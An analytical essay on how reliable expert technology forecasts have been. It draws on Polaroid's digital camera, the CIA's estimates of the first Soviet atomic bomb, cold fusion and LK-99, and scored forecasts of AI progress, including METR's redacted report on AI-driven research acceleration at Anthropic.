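Giovanni Gavetti describes what happened next in the Tuck School of Business's *The Business Case For An Open Mind*. The group first worked on a digital camera that would print its own pictures, but the technology wasn't ready. It turned to a camera without a printer and by 1993 had a working one-megapixel prototype, arguably the first meant for consumers. Senior managers objected because the camera would sell no film, and the group had to work instead on a digital X-ray machine, which flopped.

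Polaroid had a prototype of its PDC-2000 digital camera in 1992 but did not announce the camera until March 1996, according to Digitalkameramuseum's *Polaroid PDC-2000*. It cost roughly $3,000 to $5,000. In 1997 more than 90% of Polaroid's revenue still came from established products, and digital imaging had lost at least $120 million. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

Polaroid is a poor example of experts failing to foresee a technology, because it foresaw digital photography and spent heavily to prepare for it. It failed to act on what it had foreseen. Gavetti thinks this is usual, and that most firms that fail like this expected a major shift but invested halfheartedly because it clashed with top managers' beliefs about the business. He bases this on his impression of well-known failures rather than a count of cases.

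A firm's decision to reject a new technology can rest on a forecast about its customers. Suppose film earns 70 cents on each dollar of sales, digital cameras earn 35, and each dollar spent on a digital camera is a dollar not spent on film. Selling the camera then pays only if there is more than a 50% chance that the customer would have given up film anyway. A manager could agree with the engineers that digital cameras would work and still reject them, by assuming that most customers would stay with film. If Polaroid's managers assumed that, they were wrong about their customers rather than about the electronics.

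It's also unclear whether selling the camera sooner would have saved Polaroid. Boston Magazine's *Losing Focus* (2006) lists other explanations for the collapse, including the debt Polaroid took on to fend off a takeover in 1988. Kodak, its larger rival, did go into digital cameras. In *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (2023), Vinokurova questions the usual story that Kodak underestimated the change. In 1981, Vince Barabba, Kodak's head of market intelligence, concluded that digital photography could replace film and that the company had about ten years to prepare.

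Kodak became the largest maker of digital cameras in North America, with 28% of the market, but still went bankrupt. King points out that digital cameras were a small business with narrow margins and no film to sell afterward. Fujifilm did better by using its knowledge of chemistry to make other products, such as coatings for flat-panel displays. A film company that correctly forecast digital photography may therefore have had a reason to leave photography.

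### Scientists and officials

Scientists and officials have budgets and programs to protect, as well as their reputations. Henderson and Clark suggest that their idea could extend to other work that organizations divide into linked parts. They tested it only on aligners, so applying it to laboratories and government agencies is an argument by analogy.

The analogy is closest for expert panels. An agency that appoints one specialist for each component of a technology may get accurate forecasts of every component and still miss what the components can do together, as Perkin-Elmer did. Its regular users can also mislead it by asking for a better version of what they already have, as disk-drive customers did with their suppliers.

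The Human Genome Project shows how hard it is to separate technical doubts from commitment to a program. The project planned to map large sections of DNA first and then sequence each one. In 1997 James Weber and Eugene Myers proposed breaking up the whole genome at once and having a computer reassemble the pieces. The geneticist Philip Green argued against the idea in print, partly on the grounds that repeated stretches of DNA would make the computer reassemble the pieces incorrectly, and the project kept to its plan.

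Myers joined Celera, a company that by 2000 had helped assemble most of the fruit fly's genome this way. But its 2001 draft of the human genome also used the public project's data, and scientists disputed whether the method would have worked without that data. Green's objection would have been just as serious if no program had depended on the older method.

An official may decline to fund a new method because they think it won't work, because they think it won't work soon, or because it doesn't fit the program. A refusal for the last reason is not a forecast and shouldn't count as expert evidence that the method will fail.

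## Judging from old or withheld evidence

Forecasters with no product to defend and no favorite method can still be badly wrong if they lack important facts. Those facts may be secret, known only to another office, or too new to have reached the forecaster. The American analysts who tried to predict the first Soviet atomic bomb had all three problems.

### The bomb that was due in 1953

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on August 29, 1949. On September 20, CIA analysts wrote that the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. President Truman announced the test three days later (Burr, 2009).

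Many of the analysts were physicists and engineers who had worked on intelligence for the Manhattan Project. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how their estimates changed.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | "almost certain" not before 1951 | none given, but doubtful before 1953 |
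| July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| August 24, 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

In 1946 the analysts called their figures "at best educated guesswork". Over the next two years the estimates became more precise but less accurate. In the July 1948 memo to Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter called a Soviet bomb by mid-1950 only "remotely possible". He also passed on a report that the Soviet leadership had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947.

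### Uranium, calcium and a missing start date

Soviet security was so tight that the analysts had to rely on indirect estimates, above all of the uranium supply. The United States controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, which was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2%. From prewar geological surveys, the analysts concluded that a shortage would hold the Soviets back. But by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western analysts didn't know about. British intelligence also assumed a shortage, and in 1948 predicted a Soviet bomb by January 1951.

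The CIA had evidence against this assumption. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of purified calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium. In June the analysts acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they dismissed this good evidence because, by their doubtful estimate, the Soviets lacked the ore to supply them.

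The same June report included a worst case. The analysts assumed that the Soviets had at best just started a small test reactor and would then move as fast as the Americans, who had taken 31 months from their first reactor to their first explosion. That gave January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit". In fact, the first Soviet reactor had started in Moscow in December 1946. With that date, the same calculation gives August 1949, the month of the first Soviet bomb test.

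The American timetable was almost exact for this one interval, although Steury considers it a poor guide because the Soviets had German scientists, stolen secrets and the knowledge that a bomb would work. The analysts did not know when the interval began. They also assumed until at least 1950 that spying had not helped the Soviets, but according to Burr it saved them a year or two.

By July 1949 the analysts were more confident. A State Department cover note to that month's estimate cited "positive reliable intelligence" in place of educated guesses. It proved that the Soviets were producing heavy water, one of two materials then suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. If they used only heavy water, they couldn't have a bomb before mid-1951. The other material was graphite. The note reported not even "low grade rumors" of a Soviet supply, but added that a graphite reactor could not be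 ruled out. The Soviets made the plutonium for their first bomb in a graphite reactor.

### Two reports on the same day

On September 3, 1949, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. The detection network had raised 111 earlier alerts, all with natural causes. On September 9, the CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949) listed an atomic explosion in Asia as one possible source of the dust, along with volcanoes and gas from an American plutonium plant. On September 20, a panel that included Vannevar Bush wrote to the Air Force supporting the conclusion that the Soviets had tested a bomb. The same day, other CIA analysts repeated the mid-1953 date for a first Soviet bomb. Burr attributes this to their lack of contact with the people doing scientific intelligence.

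Hillenkoetter told Congress in October that the CIA had been wrong by only "a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, the earliest date the analysts had thought possible for a Soviet test. CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949) likewise compared the test only with that date. The test came almost four years before the date the analysts had thought most probable. Even by Hillenkoetter's count it came ten months early, so the experts clearly missed it.

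Some of it was unavoidable, since nobody in Washington could have looked up when a secret reactor in Moscow had started. But the CIA had the calcium reports in its own files. Willard Machle, the agency's head of scientific intelligence, complained that the estimates of Soviet ore rested entirely on geological reasoning. The office responsible wrote roughly 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

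### A forecast overtaken before the survey closed

AI forecasters have far more evidence than the CIA had, but their evidence goes out of date much faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes *time horizons* for leading models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task.

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters to predict the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the experts' median forecast as 3.4 hours.

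On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts had expected the record to rise by 1.9 hours in about eight months, but it had already risen by 1.6 hours before the survey closed. Someone who knew this result would have had little reason to expect a rise of only another 18 minutes by December. The superforecasters' median forecast was 3.5 hours, so skill at forecasting did not make up for the missing result.

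### Late surveys and old models

Survey results can also be old by the time anyone reads them. One survey of AI researchers collected its answers in December 2024 but did not appear until September 2026. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, report interviews from August and September 2025 in a paper released the following March. If a capability grows exponentially, then during the delay it is multiplied by

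2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

If capability on that measure doubled every six months, to use an illustrative rate, the best systems would be 2.2 times as capable after a seven-month delay as those the respondents knew, and about 11 times as capable after 21 months. The delay most weakens opinions about current systems and forecasts for the next year or two.

An expert's own experience can also be out of date. Someone who found a free chatbot useless for their work in 2024 may have been right about that chatbot, but free versions are often weaker than paid ones, and newer models have since replaced both. Survey organizers can allow for this only if they ask respondents which models they have used, and when.

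### Models that stay inside the company

Even an expert who tries every public model may not have seen the best ones. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the strongest coding and research systems for their own use. On the narrower question of models that can meaningfully speed up AI research, 20 gave a clear answer. Half of those 20 expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason given for secrecy was to keep an advantage over competitors. The main argument for release was that companies need the revenue.

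The interviewers invited 182 people and found some participants through personal contacts, so these shares may not represent the field. Researchers at leading AI companies took the idea of explosive growth more seriously than academics did. They may have seen evidence that academics hadn't, or people who already expect rapid progress may be more likely to join such companies.

A few outsiders do get access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes testing the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In August 2026, METR staff began eleven weeks of work at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

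### How fast Anthropic is moving

METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On an index that combines many benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

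The result depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single step up and the pace was otherwise unchanged. The internal models rule out that reading. But public data had shown an earlier acceleration. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first of these came out in 2024, so METR's baseline period includes some of that gain.

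The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within days. The group predicts when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect it to happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

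They calculate that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which roughly matches attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If METR is right, people known for expecting rapid progress underestimated how fast it would be.

They wrote the update quickly and warned that it might contain modeling errors. They named METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as their biggest single source of evidence. In that report, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers. Full access might not settle the question, since METR added that much of the redacted evidence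 had several plausible interpretations.

The redactions have caused a political dispute in Britain. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give a parliamentary committee the full report. In a letter of December 4, White (2026) broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make its work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

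Google had reached a different conclusion about its own work a month before METR published. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It adds that some parts of the work are becoming automated, with humans still involved.

Both findings could be true, because they concern different companies and progress on well-specified benchmark tasks is not the same as the speed of a whole research program. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

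### Access and reliability

Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people found METR's result surprising, because staff at AI companies had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up. He thought outsiders should have believed them. But Google's staff, who also have inside knowledge, reported no significant acceleration. Outsiders also can't easily tell a sincere warning from a sales pitch.

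Anthropic has a financial interest in whether AI is seen to be speeding up its research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes the company's filing for a planned share sale, in which it told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Investors may pay more for a company whose AI helps build better AI. But the same claim invites regulation, and in August Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version of the same report it called it plausible that the factor exceeded two. Knowing that a company has an interest therefore doesn't tell an outsider whether to adjust its figures up or down.

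Insiders can also be sincerely wrong about their own work. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, reached a similar figure by a different method. Progress depends on computing power for experiments and training as well as on research labor, so doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the labor. She estimates that it would take a four- to ninefold increase in labor at first, and perhaps a tenfold increase now that the easier discoveries are gone.

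Her calculation depends on METR's estimate and a simple model of research, and she calls the result very uncertain, so the match is weak support for the staff's figure. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that the answers provided little evidence about overall risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the framing of the questions, and the difficulty of giving calibrated answers to such surveys.

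METR took no payment from Anthropic and had less reason than the staff to favor a particular answer. But it needed the company's permission to see the data and had to accept its redactions. In 1949 the United States could collect radioactive dust over the Pacific without asking Moscow. Outsiders have no comparable way to measure the pace of work inside an AI company. They can test its models after release, which will show whether the internal scores were accurate, but not how much of the research was done by AI.

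## How often doubting experts are right

Rutherford's "moonshine" speech is famous because physicists soon found a way to release nuclear energy. People who collect such cases start from a breakthrough and look for an expert who had denied it, so they leave out the experts who correctly denied something that never came.

The philosopher Toby Ord and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had used Rutherford, Fermi and Wilbur Wright as evidence against trusting experts. *Failures in technology forecasting?* objects that a handful of cases can't show how reliable experts are if someone chose them because the experts were wrong. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that most arguments about long-range forecasting are anecdotal on both sides, with believers listing forecasts that came true and skeptics listing ones that failed.

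### What an expert "no" is worth

Someone deciding whether to believe an expert who doubts that a jump is coming needs to know how often such doubts turn out wrong. A list of misses is instead evidence about how often experts doubted the jumps that did come, and the two rates can be very different.

Take 1,000 proposed advances, of which 100 will produce a jump, so that the prior chance is 10%. Suppose experts say "no" to 95% of the 900 that won't, which is 855. If they also say "no" to 70 of the 100 that will, they say it 925 times in all and are wrong 70 times. Their "no" lowers the chance of a jump from 10% to about 7.6%. If they say "no" to only 20 of the 100, they are wrong 20 times in 875, and the chance falls to about 2.3%. In general,

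chance of a jump after a "no" = *p* × *m* ÷ (*p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × *c*)

where *p* is the prior chance, *m* is the share of coming jumps that experts reject, and *c* is the share of other proposals that they reject.

The experts who miss 70% of jumps are still right more than 92% of the time when they say "no", but someone who said "no" to everything would be right 90% of the time. Even if the experts missed all 100 jumps, the chance of a jump after a "no" would be 100 in 955, or 10.5%. So although a long list of misses can be a reason to ignore an expert's doubt, it is hardly ever a reason to expect what the expert doubts.

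Counts of past discontinuities give a rough prior, although one in ten is the chance over a technology's whole history, and the chance in any one year is far lower. The value of *c* is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because nobody keeps a full list of advances that never came, or of what experts thought about each. Its exact value matters little here. If experts rejected only 80% of the proposals that fail, the two answers would be 8.9% and 2.7%.

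The share of jumps that experts missed matters much more, and researchers could measure it. They would need a list of jumps compiled without regard to who was surprised, and would then look up what experts had said before each one. In a comment on *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Kokotajlo suggested doing this with the discontinuities that AI Impacts had collected. Some entries, such as the Pyramid of Djoser, can't be checked because no earlier forecasts survive. The closest thing to an answer is Korzekwa's impression that experts usually disagreed right up to the event.

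Kokotajlo also defended using hand-picked cases. If only about 100 technologies count as the most important, and nuclear weapons and airplanes are two of them, then at least 2% of the most important advances took almost everyone by surprise. The reasoning is sound, but it only sets a minimum for *m* and doesn't show how often an expert's doubt turns out to be wrong.

### Quotations that nobody can trace

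Invented quotations make experts look worse than they were. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. Nobody has found a record of the remark from that time. The most likely origin is a speech that his son, Thomas Watson Jr., gave to IBM's shareholders in 1953. He told them that the company had expected five orders from a sales trip for its new 701 computer but got 18.

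Ken Olsen, who founded the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, seems to have said in 1977 that nobody had any reason to keep a computer at home. He later explained that he had meant a central computer that would run the household, switching the lights and planning the meals. He gave this explanation after the remark had become famous, so it is weaker evidence than a transcript of the talk would be, but it is consistent with his family having computers at home.

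Researchers repeat such lines too. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) quotes a Boeing engineer as saying that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than the 247, which held ten people, but it neither names the engineer nor cites a source.

### Doubts that proved right

In March 1989 two chemists at the University of Utah, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. They said this produced more heat than any chemical reaction could explain.

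Physicists quickly pointed out that the radiation was missing. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they release about 3.7 million electron volts on average, and about half the time they release a neutron. One watt of heat from this reaction would come with nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill someone standing nearby within hours. Laboratories at Caltech, MIT and Harwell in England repeated the experiment and found no sign of fusion. That autumn, a panel for the US Department of Energy concluded that the evidence was not persuasive. In 2019 a team with funding from Google reported that several years of new experiments had produced no evidence of the effect.

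In July 2023 a South Korean group claimed that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, superconducts at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to about 127°C. Specialists had seen so many unconfirmed claims like this that they called them "unidentified superconducting objects". Within about a month, other laboratories had traced the sample's sudden drop in resistance to copper sulfide, an impurity whose structure changes at just over 100°C. A group in Stuttgart grew pure crystals of LK-99 and found that they were insulators.

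Specialists in the same field had wrongly believed until 1986 that superconductivity was impossible above 30 kelvin. Both times, repeating the experiment settled the matter quickly. Other laboratories confirmed the copper-oxide superconductors within months.

These two cases are also hand-picked, so treating them as a sample could easily be misleading. Both concern results that somebody claimed to have already, so they are good evidence that experts can recognize a bad experiment, but weaker evidence about forecasts like Bush's, which concerned what engineers would achieve over many years.

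### When experts expected too much

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They couldn't in 1985, and in late 2026 there is still much physical work they can't do. In 1957 he also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after his deadline.

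Fusion power has an even longer record of missed dates. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would find a way to control fusion within two decades. In 2022 a laser experiment in California released more energy from fusion than the laser delivered to the fuel, but the equipment drew about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the fusion released. As of late 2026, no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. Some of these forecasts depended on money that never came. A US government plan of 1976 gave dates between 1990 and 2005 for a demonstration reactor, depending on the budget, and showed that level funding might never produce one.

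Chris Urmson, who led Google's driverless car project, said in 2015 that his team was determined that his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving license at 16. His son has since turned 16. By 2026 Waymo, which grew out of the project, was carrying passengers without a driver in several American cities, but people still do nearly all the driving.

Hinton was right about neural networks when most of his field doubted them, but his record on radiology is worse. In 2016 he said, "People should stop training radiologists now," because deep learning would obviously do better within five years, though he added that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the forecast as missed and reports that the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Those figures show that the advice was bad, since hospitals are short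 of radiologists, but they don't directly measure whether software reads scans better. Hinton also didn't say which scans or what test he had in mind.

Bold predictions like these are easier to remember than cautious ones, so they may not represent what most experts thought. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints a poll of 67 computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie took in about 1972. The paper labels the answers as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. If so, only 18 expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 44 thought it would take about 50 years or longer.

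At a Dartmouth conference in 2006, 100 of 123 people said that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. Those answers now look too cautious, although the 50 years don't end until 2056.

### Checking whole lists of forecasts

Checking every forecast on a list is a fairer test. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research group, published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight judges rated each forecast on a five-point scale, from a remarkable success to "What were they thinking?" About 45 of the 100 had an average rating good enough to count as accurate.

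Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concludes that they were hugely overconfident, though he admits that their wording is somewhat ambiguous. It is also hard to tell how difficult the forecasts were, because nobody asked other experts about the same list in 1967.

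About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, while in every other field less than about half were. The judges gave some of their best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and satellite broadcasts to homes, and some of their worst to forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) argues that anyone in 1966 who had assumed that materials, transport and drugs would keep changing at their past pace would have expected far more change than occurred. Electronics was the one large field where they would have expected too little.

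Other researchers have checked larger or more recent collections of forecasts. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) studied short- and long-term technology forecasts. Carie Mullins, one of those colleagues, then led *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), a study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, which also covered subjects such as population and the economy. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected forecasts for 2020 from five sources, one of them a novel, and had ten senior US Army scientists score them.

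| Study | Forecasts checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | about 45% accurate |
| Fye and colleagues | about 300 | 38–39% right up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Mullins | 435 | 35% right (37% for technology) |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | average score of 0.76 out of 1 |

Different scoring rules explain part of the gap between 14% and 76%. Fye and Mullins allowed an error of 30% of the forecast period, so a weapon forecast in 1995 for 2020 would have to appear between mid-2012 and mid-2027. Kott and Perconti would accept a fully tested prototype anywhere in the world by 2020, even if it had appeared in 1997. Like Albright, Kott and Perconti found that forecasts about information did better than others. Forecasts about sensors, computing and command systems averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armor and vehicles averaged 0.65.

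The 30% rule also favors long forecasts. Mullins found about the same success rate for ten-year forecasts as for those of more than twenty years, but the rule allowed a six-year window for a ten-year forecast and an eighteen-year window for a thirty-year one.

Expert panels in Mullins's study were right in 10 of 61 cases (16%), compared with 38 of 80 (48%) for forecasts that extended a numerical trend. Mullins estimated that a random guess would have been right 21% of the time. However, all but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation study, so the result may reflect that study more than experts in general.

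Mullins's figures don't support Fye and colleagues' earlier conclusion that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen. (They had found numerical methods best at predicting when.) After Mullins removed outliers, 19 of the 58 events that experts predicted had happened at some point, compared with 52 of the 78 predicted from numerical trends. But many of the trend forecasts concerned population, which changes more predictably than technology.

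### Predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would match human abilities. The most common predictions were for 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. By 2012, 15 of the predictions had failed, all because they gave a date that was too early. No other kind of failure was possible yet, because human-level AI had not arrived, and a date that was too late could not be proved wrong until it did.

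Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as non-experts'. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) showed that this finding came from a misread spreadsheet, and both men agreed. The column they had used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

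When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those from researchers working specifically on human-level AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. The people most committed to the goal expected it soonest, though both groups were small.

### Whether errors lean early or late

Both Fye and Mullins found that events came sooner than predicted about as often as they came later. But a researcher can measure an error in years only if the event has happened, and in Mullins's main analysis, 187 of the 423 predicted events had not happened. Some of those predictions were about population or the economy and could have failed in either direction. Even so, when they are included, forecasters more often expected too much than too little.

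The expert forecasts in Mullins's study, nearly all of them from RAND, erred in both directions. Most of the predicted events had not happened, but the 19 that did happen occurred on average about six years earlier than predicted. The forecasts were worded vaguely, so the dates of those events are uncertain. The RAND panel's predictions for 1984, for example, included a light rocket weapon for soldiers, which sounds like the bazooka of 1942.

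These studies mostly test what experts said would happen. Kott and Perconti point out that they didn't count technologies that nobody had forecast, and that missing one can be as serious as making a false prediction. If experts endorse 100 proposals and 45 succeed, their success rate is 45% no matter how many of the proposals they rejected also succeed.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) is more useful because it includes predictions that nothing would change. Fewer than half of all the American predictions in the study had come true or were coming true. Predictions of no change were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change, and specialists predicted developments in their own fields no better than other people did.

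That seems to conflict with the calculation above, in which even poor experts are right more than 92% of the time when they say "no", because the calculation assumes a prior chance of only 10%. The proposals that experts reject in print probably had a better chance than most, since people seldom publish doubts about an idea that nobody takes seriously. If the prior chance is 50%, the chance of a jump is still about 42% after a "no" from experts who miss 70% of jumps, and about 17% after a "no" from experts who miss 20%.

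## How expert forecasts of AI progress have scored

Few older technology forecasts came with probabilities, and the people scoring them often had to guess what the forecasters meant. Since 2022, researchers have asked AI specialists and superforecasters for dated numerical forecasts about AI, and some of these can now be scored because their dates have passed. Most groups underestimated how fast AI systems would improve, especially in mathematics. Their forecasts of AI's economic effects were more accurate.

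### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half domain experts. For four months they forecast threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They answered 172 questions, 38 of which now have known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results.

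| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Actual scores should beat a well-calibrated forecaster's median estimate half the time, so on average that forecaster would give a 50% chance, not one near 100%, to a score at least as high as the actual one. By that standard, the domain experts were nearly right about QuALITY, but their probabilities for MATH and MMLU were too low. The superforecasters' probabilities were too low on all three. Both groups did worst on the Olympiad.

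Better language models raised all four scores together, so these results are not independent of each other. If they were, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If they were completely dependent, the chance would be 2.3%, the figure for the least likely result. The true figure is somewhere in between, so the superforecasters clearly missed, but nobody can say exactly by how much.

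Over all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as domain experts. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. One reason may be that domain experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in climate technology as well as in AI. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines removed 10,000 tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 tons and domain experts 600,000.

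Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have been slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

The institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule would have been useless for MATH scores. The result is a good reason to start a forecast from the trend, but it doesn't show that a formula would have predicted the AI results. The institute also found no link between participants' accuracy on these questions and how likely they thought a global catastrophe was.

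### Milestones in the researcher surveys

AI Impacts surveyed published AI researchers about the future of their field in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In 2016, 352 researchers responded, and their combined forecast was that AI would outperform people at translating languages by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026 and driving trucks by 2027.

In a 2023 article in the magazine *Asterisk*, Scott Alexander reviewed the researchers' 2016 milestone forecasts and judged them about right. His judgment is fair for tasks the researchers expected AI to do within about ten years. AI could translate roughly when they predicted and write essays about three years earlier than they predicted. Driverless trucks now carry freight on some American highways, but they can't yet replace truck drivers in general.

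In 2023, nobody could yet tell whether the longer-range forecasts were too late. In 2016, researchers had expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, in about 2050. AI had passed that level by 2026. The forecasts for early milestones would still look roughly accurate today, but the Putnam forecast was more than twenty years too late.

The researchers also revised their forecasts sharply between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which asked mostly identical questions 14 months apart. AI Impacts reports that the expected dates for human-level performance moved one to five decades earlier. At least one of the two sets of forecasts must therefore have been badly wrong.

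### A good year for enthusiasts

The most accurate median forecasts came from people who follow AI closely and were forecasting only a year ahead. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers and followers to predict several numbers for the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that 421 people took part, and 73% of them said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. They were far from typical, since half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

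| Measure | Latest value given | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
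| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Timing helped the survey's respondents with FrontierMath. OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey, and the model's score of 24% was already higher than respondents' median forecast until then for the end of 2025. Later respondents raised their forecasts, and the final median was almost exactly right. With Cybench, some respondents didn't extend the existing trend, and some thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because these might suggest dangerous hacking skills.

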